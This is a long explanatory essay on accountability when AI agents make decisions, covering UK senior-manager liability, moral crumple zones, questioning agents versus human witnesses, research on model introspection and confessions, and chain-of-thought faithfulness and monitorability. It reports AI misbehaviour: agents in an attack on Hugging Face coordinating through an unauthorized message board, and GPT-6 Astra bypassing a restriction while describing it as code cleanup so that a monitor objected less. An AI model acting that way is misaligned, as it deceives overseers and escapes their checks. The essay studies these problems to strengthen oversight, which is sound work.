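Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a manager's crime makes the company guilty. Here the process starts with the firm's breach, and the statement of responsibilities is then used to identify the person who must answer for it.

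The regime only partly tests Thompson's remedy, because it gives duties to executives who already run the business. A head of lending knows her department but is not independent of it. The regulators have to supply the independence, and a parliamentary committee in turn questions them.

Regulators have punished few senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He had done this himself, so a statement of responsibilities wasn't needed to identify him. The case of Carlos Abarca is a better test of naming the responsible person in advance. He was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018, leaving many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB had relied on a main supplier, which used many subcontractors. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca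 £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly, including checking that the supplier was ready. Overseeing such services was his job, so the supplier's failure did not excuse him.

A small number of fines might mean that managers now take more care, or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. The official evaluations do not settle which. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour, but they were judging themselves, and the PRA had no comparable group of firms outside the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes from ten years' experience that several statutory requirements add paperwork without improving conduct. Some firms told the Treasury that the annual certificate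 had become a formality.

The government and the regulators consulted on changes in July 2025 and want to halve the regime's burden on firms. In April 2026 the government said it would remove the certification rules and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute, leaving regulators to write their own. It would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. These changes need an Act of Parliament. The regulators have already made smaller changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). For example, a firm that loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can act until the regulator decides. The law firm HFW (2026) notes that the conduct rules for senior managers also apply to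 these stand-ins while they fill the post.

Firms also complained about having to update statements of responsibilities for minor changes, such as a temporary delegation. Their objection to the paperwork is reasonable, but an investigator may need to know about these changes. If a manager hands a supplier's contract to a deputy for three weeks and the system fails in the second week, an outdated statement will lead the investigator to the wrong person. Some respondents suggested that firms could record small changes internally, which would be enough if firms kept the records and regulators could see them.

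The rating agencies Thompson discusses remain outside the regime. A 2023 Act gave the government power to include them, but the Treasury currently has no plans to use it.

### Reasonable steps when AI decides

In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether firms should name a senior manager specifically for AI. Most respondents thought this unnecessary, and the regulators have continued to rely on existing senior manager roles. A manager therefore answers for AI in her area much as she answers for staff and suppliers.

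What she has to do is less clear. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that regulators have issued no guidance on what counts as reasonable steps for AI, though in past cases they stressed the governance of computer migrations. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators for doing too little about AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* explains that the MPs asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on AI, and how they will answer for any harm. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the FCA and the Bank agreed to take steps. RPC's *AI in financial services* describes a review of AI in retail finance that the FCA began soon after the Committee reported.

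Guidance of this kind could cover whether a manager had the system tested on cases with known answers, had staff check a sample of live decisions, and could switch it off. The guidance could not reasonably require her to predict every output of a language model. Suppose a bank uses a chain of AI agents to refuse loans, and the agents overlook the second page of each application. A manager who had 500 refusals checked each month would probably find the fault. One who accepted the supplier's word that the agents were accurate would be in much the same position as Abarca.

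### The people behind a chain of agents

Four roles matter when an office uses AI agents. A developer trains the model, a deployer decides to use it for a purpose, an operator runs it from day to day, and suppliers provide data, tools or computing. One organization may fill several of these roles.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. All four barriers could appear if the benefits office's agents wrongly stop a payment:

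- Many hands: the developer, the contractor that runs the agents, and the office all contributed.
- Bugs: people treat errors in software as inevitable, so the contractor describes the missed page as the sort of mistake that language models make.
- The computer as scapegoat: the office tells the mother that "the system" decided.
- Ownership without liability: the developer owns the model, but its licence disclaims responsibility for what the model does.

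Naming a director makes it harder to use the first three as excuses, because the mother knows who must explain the decision. But it does not change the licence, and the developer may still owe the family nothing.

The named person may also be unable to see much of the chain. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), describe AI services as sets of companies linked by flows of data. Each company usually knows its immediate partners but not those beyond its "accountability horizon", the limit of what it can see. The benefits office knows its contractor but may not know which company supplies the contractor's payroll search.

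Control has a similar limit. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In a shared environment, no organization can correct another's agents on its own. When agents meet on the open internet, there may be no common authority. The director can change her own agents' instructions, but if the false wage came from a payroll company's agent, she can only complain, enforce a contract or stop using it.

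Some researchers want to record who delegated what to which agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending the systems that already let one website act for a person on another. Signed credentials would identify the user, the agent, and the scope of the authority the user gave the agent. A payroll company could then check that the benefits office had authorized an agent to ask what someone earns, and an investigator could later trace the request to a person.

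Such a record shows that an agent had permission to act but not why it acted, and an agent can misuse a valid permission. It also covers only delegation through official channels. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents gave one another assignments on an unauthorized message board, where they would have had no reason to issue credentials.

Accountability requires someone with the standing to ask questions, as well as a known identity. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that AI agents could demand explanations from one another and provide them. An orchestrator might require the exemptions agent to justify its finding, then give that agent a better plan. This could catch a missing page before the payment stops. But it would not give the mother anyone to question, so a delegation record for a public decision should end with a human who must answer to her.

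### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming a person is that the organization may pick someone who could not have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

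One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. But automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over suddenly with unreliable readings.

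Suppose the benefits office makes a clerk approve every order that the agents issue. If she handles 400 in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, too little time to read a file. The record will still show her approval. Solozobov concedes that such records cannot by themselves distinguish a real human review from a ceremonial one. A careful delegation record could therefore make her position worse, because it would prove that she approved the order but would not show that she had no time to question it.

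The objection is weaker against senior managers, who can usually hire staff, change a supplier or delay a launch. Abarca had powers of this kind. But a manager may have little control over a model she can neither inspect nor retrain. The prospect of blame can also make people too cautious. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who observed that people who expect to answer for their actions take fewer risks and resist change. Some extra caution is welcome, though, when a director is deciding whether agents may stop a family's income.

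Defenders of named responsibility can reply that an organization must give the named person control along with the duty. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) develops this reply from a Dutch scandal in which the government used a self-learning system to flag applications for childcare benefits as possible fraud, partly on the basis of income and citizenship. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned.

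An official who works with such a system often has no independent evidence against its output, so she can't justify overruling it in a particular case. Sattlegger and colleagues therefore distinguish her duty to do the task well from a "meta-task responsibility", the duty to make it possible for her to do the task well. Whoever designs the work must give her enough knowledge, freedom and capacity. She should find out whether the system is acceptable before relying on it, and check more carefully when mistakes would do more harm.

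The clerk would need fewer files, access to the evidence, and permission to refuse an order without penalty. The director would need the agents' transcripts, money for testing, a contractual right to inspect suppliers' work, and the authority to switch the agents off. Sattlegger and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin, write that such a person must then satisfy herself that a working process exists, check it from time to time, and change it if it stops working.

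If the director asks for these powers and her superiors refuse, much of the blame for a later failure moves to them, but she may be negligent if she never asks. This is consistent with Thompson's tests. She does not have to foresee everything a model might do, because she can limit what the agents may do without human approval. But if nobody at the office can obtain even that much control, naming a director only decides in advance whom to blame, and the office should not let the agents stop payments.

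## Asking people and AI agents why they acted

After reading every document about a decision, an inquirer can often question the people who made it. American courts discourage this when those people are officials, but auditors and public inquiries do it routinely. In the benefits office, an auditor might ask an officer why she recorded that no exemption applied to the mother.

The officer may know things that nobody wrote down, such as that her team stopped asking for the backs of forms after a supervisor complained about delays. She can also answer questions that the file was not designed to cover, such as whether she had doubts about the wage. Questioning can expose contradictions too. If she says she read the whole form, the auditor can ask her where the carers' box is. If she wrongly says it is on the front page, she has probably never seen it.

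Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers about the attack on Hugging Face and learned this kind of unrecorded context from them. Several described the models' habit of setting up improvised message boards, a habit that began before almost all of the transcripts. One suggested that the agents might have acted on requests from strangers because they were trained to collaborate.

Inquirers have long known to check whether a witness is lying or has forgotten. Psychologists have found that even an honest witness with a good memory may be wrong about her own reasons.

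### How well people know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of them, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

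In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Students who had memorized "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Memorizing such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. But the students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

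Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students judge a job applicant from a file whose details the experimenters varied. The students' accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of people who had never read the file. Critics replied that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that reanalysing the data showed the students had some access to their own reasoning. These critics thought researchers should ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it at all.

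In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection to the stockings experiment. Shoppers who compare items one by one from left to right may come to favour the last one they examine. Position would then affect the choice only by changing how the stockings seemed, and a shopper who said "this pair felt softer" could be accurately reporting the consideration she acted on. The softness would be her motivating reason, though a false one, and the position would be only a cause. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the shoppers were wrong about their reasons, but an auditor who relied on their answers would still miss the effect of position.

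In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of the 354 such trials, and in at most 26% when the count included people who later said they had noticed something. In the remaining trials, participants explained a choice they had not made, about as confidently and in as much detail as they explained real ones. One participant cited a liking for earrings, although the woman that participant had actually chosen wore none.

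Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later used a similar trick to reverse people's written answers to a survey on moral questions. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own.

These experiments show that people can sincerely invent reasons for something they never chose, but not that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little, so participants may have been less attentive than an officer deciding whether a family keeps its income. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped participants recall step by step how they had chosen. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interviews may have made them more suspicious as well as improving their recall, but either way, how the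 interviewer asked made a large difference.

An auditor should therefore ask the officer for her account before showing her the decision sheet. Otherwise, if the sheet records her vote wrongly, she may defend a finding she never made. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report what they are attending to more reliably than they explain it afterwards, so "Which pages did you look at?" is a safer question than "Why did you find no exemption?"

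### What is lost when an instance ends

Now suppose the office runs on AI agents, and the agent that checks exemptions has reported "No exemption found". Once its run ends, only the parts of its context that the harness saved survive. The model remains, but its weights, the numbers that the developer set by training, contain no trace of the mother or her form, because running a model does not ordinarily change them.

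Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the July incident. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that, in its chain of thought, discussed seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. It could read the messages, as any other agent could, but it had lost the reasoning that led to them.

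### Four substitutes for a witness

An investigator cannot question the original instance, but she has four other options.

| What she does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | what the agent received, wrote and did | whether its written reasoning produced the finding |
| Give the transcript to a fresh instance of the same model | possible readings of unclear passages | whether those readings are right |
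| Rerun the original situation many times | how likely the finding was | which inputs made it likely |
| Rerun it with one input changed | whether that input makes a difference, and how much | the effect of anything she did not think to change |

The exemptions agent's transcript would include the one-page scan. But investigators outside a company often lack such records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident reporting is not sufficient for understanding incidents that involve agents, and incident databases usually do not include the agent's chain of thought.

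A fresh instance can help an investigator interpret a long or obscure transcript. Suppose the exemptions agent wrote "form complete" before reporting its finding. A fresh instance asked what this meant might answer that the agent took the front page for the whole form, or that it had only checked that every box on the page was filled in. Both suggestions are useful, but the fresh instance is interpreting the same record the investigator has, not remembering the event. Phrasing the answer in the first person, as in "I assumed there was only one page", adds no evidence.

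An investigator could restore the original instance's exact context instead of pasting the transcript into a new conversation. A language model computes its internal activity from the text in its context, so an unchanged model would produce almost the same activity as before. This is the closest an investigator can come to questioning the original instance, and it may be worth doing. But the model can draw only on its weights and what the office stored, and its explanation is new text written after the decision. If the harness had summarized or deleted part of the context, restoring the rest would not recover it.

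The investigator can also rerun the situation, which shows how often the agent makes the mistake but not what led the agent to make it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different findings. If the investigator gives the agent the one-page scan 200 times and it reports no exemption in 190 of the runs, the mistake was not a rare one and has probably harmed other families. If the agent makes the mistake in only three runs, the mother was unlucky, and the office may need a second check more than new instructions.

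To find that out, the investigator can change one input. Suppose the orchestrator's instructions include a line about the office being behind on its savings target, and the finding about residence is only that the partner "probably" lives at the address. The orchestrator stops the payment without mentioning savings in its written reasoning. The investigator runs it many times with the original instructions, and it stops the payment in 80% of runs. She then deletes the line about savings, and the figure falls to 30%.

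The line therefore makes a stop much more likely. The percentages also say something about the mother's own case. Imagine that each run with the line has a twin without it, in which every random choice falls the same way. Out of 100 pairs, 80 runs stop the payment with the line and only 30 without it. So at most 30 of the 80 would have stopped the payment anyway, and the line was pivotal in at least 50 of them:

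(0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 62.5%

In at least 10 of the pairs, the payment must stop both with and without the line, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 pairs. The line therefore made the difference in at most 70 of the 80 pairs where the payment stopped with it, or 87.5%. If the investigator knows nothing else about the original run, the chance that the mother would have kept her payment without the line is between 62.5% and 87.5%. With only 100 runs of each version, the 80% and 30% figures would be uncertain by eight or nine points either way.

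An auditor could not do this with the human manager who signed because her branch was behind on its savings target. He could compare her with managers who had no target, but they would differ from her in other ways.

The method has limits. The investigator needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, and the state of every register it consulted that day. She must also choose which input to change, and Chen and colleagues' AI investigator gained little from being able to rerun failed systems. An input that changes the agent's decision may also be a cause of the decision without being a reason for it. If writing "page 1 of 2" on the scan led the agent to ask for the other page, the missing label would help explain the mistake, even though the agent never considered it.

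### What models can report about themselves

All instances of a model share some tendencies, such as giving a certain kind of evidence too much weight, and a fresh instance might be able to describe them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice, such as between flats or between refrigerators. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five features and chose the option with the higher weighted total. With only two features, for example, a character might have a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for street noise. A flat scoring 0.9 for light and 0.5 for noise gets 72 − 20 = 52, and one scoring 0.5 and 0.1 gets 40 − 4 = 36, so the character picks the first. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices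 by each character but never showed them the weights.

They then had each model make 5,000 new choices, each in a separate context, and used these choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. In other contexts, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature, without letting it state a choice from which it could infer the answer. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

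| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row is a control. The untrained models almost entirely failed to guess the same weights, so the trained ones were not relying on common sense about what people like in a flat. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had deliberately instilled.

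A correlation of 0.54 is far better than chance, but the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. Even the trained models' reports account for little more than half. An investigator would do better to estimate the weights from repeated choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did to mark the models' answers. Self-reports are easier to collect and can suggest which factors to test, but they describe how the model generally decides. A fresh instance might correctly report that it pays little attention to page numbers, but that would not establish whether the original instance noticed one.

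Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether such reports come from looking inward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than another model given the same data about that behaviour. In another, models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

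*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests the question more directly by altering a model's internal activity. Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the model registered the fact before reporting it. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice a thought in control runs without an injection. Lindsey also accepts that models invent some of their apparent self-knowledge.

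Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He placed an out-of-place word in a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the word's pattern into the model's internal activity before that point, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that a model may draw on its earlier internal activity when it explains itself, which is one reason to restore the exact context before questioning it. The experiment also shows that these explanations can be false.

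Later work has disputed what these tests measure. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the task did not require knowledge of those states. In the second, models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to the input text. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models detect that something is odd but cannot locate it.

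*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reached a more favourable result by altering a model's internal states while leaving the visible text the same. The model's reports changed with the states, so it could not have taken them from the text alone. The two findings are compatible, since a report can depend on an internal state even if the model cannot tell an internal disturbance from an external one. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) concluded that this kind of introspection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects a disturbance but does not reliably identify its content, which an investigator needs in order to learn why an agent stopped a payment.

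### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after its answer, before the run ends. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. During training, the model earned a separate reward for an honest confession, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for its answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

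That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20% of all cases and hid it in 4.4% of all cases, it would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour. The confession is also better suited to admitting a breach than to explaining one, because a model can correctly report that it ignored an instruction and still be wrong about why.

Confessing at this point has a clear advantage over later questioning, because the instance still has its whole context. If the benefits office told its exemptions agent to read every page, the agent might confess that it had received only one. The orchestrator could then ask for the back of the form before stopping the payment. But if the agent did not realize that the form had a back, it would not confess that anything was missing.

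### When investigators cannot run the model

Rerunning an agent or questioning a fresh instance requires access to the model. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal research model that most of the attacking agents ran on. It stopped running the model on 25 July, four days before the outside investigators arrived. A company update, OpenAI (2026), describes the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was still available, but its answers would be weak evidence of why the main model acted as it did.

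OpenAI had good reason to restrict the model after the attack, but the safest kind of rerun doesn't require connecting the model to other systems. An investigator can restore an agent's context up to the moment it joined the attack, let the model write its next action, and record that action without carrying it out. Repeating this with and without a message from another agent would show how much the message affected the agent's next action, though it would not reproduce the whole attack.

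OpenAI kept the model. It moved the stored versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, so a later inquiry could still test the model if OpenAI agreed.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models. Such an interview might reveal a general tendency, but it cannot establish why one instance acted as it did months earlier. The promise might not cover an experimental model like OpenAI's, which only a few staff used. Preserving a model also does not oblige the company to let outsiders run it.

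The human officer and the stored model are therefore useful for different questions. The officer may remember a supervisor's remark that appears in no document, but nobody can repeat her decision without the remark to see whether it mattered. An investigator can rerun the model hundreds of times, with and without a particular input, but only using inputs that somebody recorded. When an office uses both people and models, the investigator should ask the people about whatever was never recorded, such as why a member of staff added the line about savings to the orchestrator's instructions. She can then rerun the orchestrator without the line to find out what effect it had. The benefits office's contract would therefore have to require that the same version of the model, with its instructions and inputs, stay available at least until the mother's time to appeal runs out.

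## Whether full transcripts make AI organizations easier to read than committees

An office that runs on AI agents can keep a transcript of every step, while most committees keep a few pages of minutes. An inquirer might therefore expect to find the reasons for a decision more easily when agents made it. The argument for this has four premises:

- Storage: the office keeps everything its agents write, including their messages to one another.
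- Faithfulness: the agents' written reasoning reports the considerations that in fact produced their answers.
- Access: someone can read and understand the record.
- Candour: the agents write the same things whether or not anyone will read them.

None of the four premises is fully true of committees and departments, so agents could still be easier to read even if some of the premises are only partly true of agents.

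### What the record leaves out

Agents exchange text through software, so an office can store their messages without anyone taking notes. The record may still have gaps, as the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face did.

Agents' chains of thought can be harder to get than their messages. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models gave customers a summary of the reasoning and its length, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but some of its models showed neither by default. If the benefits office rents a model on such terms, its files may contain everything the agents did and told one another, but not how they reasoned.

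Committees usually keep less complete records. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve released both minutes and full transcripts of its rate-setting meetings, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the European Central Bank released neither, according to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017). A record of votes can also hide most of the disagreement. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found that members of the Federal Reserve's committee officially dissented 7.5% of the time, but disagreed about 30% of the time when they discussed the short-term interest rate. The paper mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private votes and 9% of published decisions.

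Even a full transcript of a committee meeting omits what members said to each other beforehand. Hansen and colleagues quote a former Federal Reserve governor, who recalled that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, used to visit each governor the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. In a department, there may be no meeting to transcribe. The officers in the benefits office talk at their desks, and the file contains only what somebody chose to write down. AI agents therefore leave a much more complete record, provided that the office can also get their reasoning.

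### Do models mention what influenced them?

To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Models often don't mention a hint they were given. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. In some of the tests, the models mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Such models may still be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study found three of them substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, but that study used only hints that tempted the models to agree with the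 user.

Suppose the line about the savings target influenced 100 of the orchestrator's 200 orders to stop a payment, and the orchestrator mentioned the line in 25 of those 100 cases. The other 175 transcripts don't mention savings, but the line influenced the orders in 75 of them. If the mother's transcript mentions savings, her lawyer can conclude that the target influenced her case, but if it doesn't, the chance that it did falls only from 50% to 43%.

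Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment suggests that people may do no better. A committee member also has no chain of thought that an inquirer can read, and a meeting transcript contains only what she was willing to say to her colleagues.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It can also mention a hint that had no influence, for instance when the model checks its finished answer against the hint. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), an unmentioned hint might lead the model to accept an argument it would otherwise recognize as bad, slightly bias many steps, or bias only how the model frames the question at the start. Researchers can look for where the hint matters by having the model redo its reasoning from different points.

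This resembles Newell and Shanks's defence of the shoppers. If the savings line only made the orchestrator more willing to treat "probably lives there" as "lives there", the orchestrator could accurately write that it stopped the payment because a partner lives in the home. It would have reported its motivating reason and left out a cause. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call every such omission unfaithful, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether savings targets affect decisions.

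The auditor needs *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can infer something about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. As *Lie to Me* explains, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate links, the first from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and the second from that reasoning to whoever monitors it. An agent has two further links, from the reasoning to the action and from the action to the monitor.

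### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

In the main tests, Astra does a task and a second model, called the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. For example, the testers add a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. Some monitors are given only the chain of thought, some only the actions and outputs, and some everything. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that reports influence every time scores 0, because it clears none of the uninfluenced cases.

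Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and frequently left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tasks.

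It did not close on two others, one of which consisted of health questions involving a patient's opinion. The testers' changes shifted Astra's answers there, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. Someone who reads only an agent's private reasoning, assuming it must be more candid than the answer, could therefore miss an open admission in the answer.

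*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three leading developers report. Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. These mixed results mean an inquirer can't assume newer models will reveal more of their reasons. The developers use different tests, so the results don't show whose models are easiest to read.

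### When a task is too long to do without writing

Defenders of transcripts can reply that a model working through a long task uses its own earlier text as working memory, so the facts it depends on have to appear there. Astra's results partly support this reply, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses what it writes. Davies and Bearman describe tests in which researchers change the chain of thought and check whether the result changes. In the benefits office, an investigator could edit the orchestrator's reasoning to say that the partner earns less than the limit, then let the orchestrator continue. If it still stops the payment, it probably wasn't relying on that statement. Another test rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does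 worse, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would not see.

Transcripts are most likely to reveal considerations that take several steps to apply. An agent that matches a wage across three registers will probably have to write down the names and dates. But if it is inclined to stop payments because the office is behind on its savings, it can act on that inclination without writing anything, since no intermediate steps are needed. Transcripts of long tasks will therefore tend to show how an agent established a fact better than why it decided a doubtful case as it did.

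Models can also do more without reasoning in text than they used to. Astra could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times longer this way than before. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra in this mode, but the result suggests that Astra depends less than earlier models on the text it does write.

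The design of future models could weaken the reply further. According to press reports, Astra is a "looped transformer", which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so it can reason more before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026).

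A partly faithful record is still useful to someone who studies many decisions. If the orchestrator mentions savings in a quarter of the cases where savings mattered, and an auditor reads ten such transcripts, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 94%.

This assumes that each transcript has the same independent chance of mentioning a given consideration. If the model consistently leaves out certain kinds of considerations, the auditor could read a thousand transcripts and learn nothing about those considerations. He can check for such omissions by rerunning some cases without the line about savings.

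### Who can read it

Developers have reasons to keep chains of thought private. Rivals could use them to train their own models, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR on agreed terms. The mother's lawyer would probably not qualify, and so would have to rely on somebody else's reading. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, publishes its transcripts on its website after five years.

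The reader must also be able to understand the text. Models sometimes use words in ways that no English speaker would. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it included "plain-language interpretations" beside the original text. A reader who relies on these interpretations has to trust whoever wrote them. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers rate each model's reasoning on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

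Volume is a problem for human records too, though on a smaller scale. The transcripts that Hansen and colleagues studied cover 149 meetings and about 5.5 million words, which one person could read in about nine working weeks at 250 words a minute. By contrast, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

Stored text is at least searchable. An auditor could take seconds to find every transcript from the past year that contains the word "savings", whereas in a department he would first have to find out which officials had talked about it. But a search matches words, which don't always show what consideration was being discussed. Hansen and colleagues note that "growth" may refer to the whole economy or only to wages. They used a program that identifies which words tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech concerns each topic.

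An AI reader can also interpret a passage, but the wording can mislead it. In OpenAI's coding tests, Astra sometimes bypassed a restriction and described this as ordinary code cleanup, and the monitor was then less likely to object. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote plainly that it was bypassing the restriction. The monitor also wrongly suspected GPT-5.6 Sol in some cases because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made a related mistake by adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. An inquirer who uses AI readers should therefore have people check a random sample of transcripts, including some in which the AI found nothing.

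### The tapes the Federal Reserve kept

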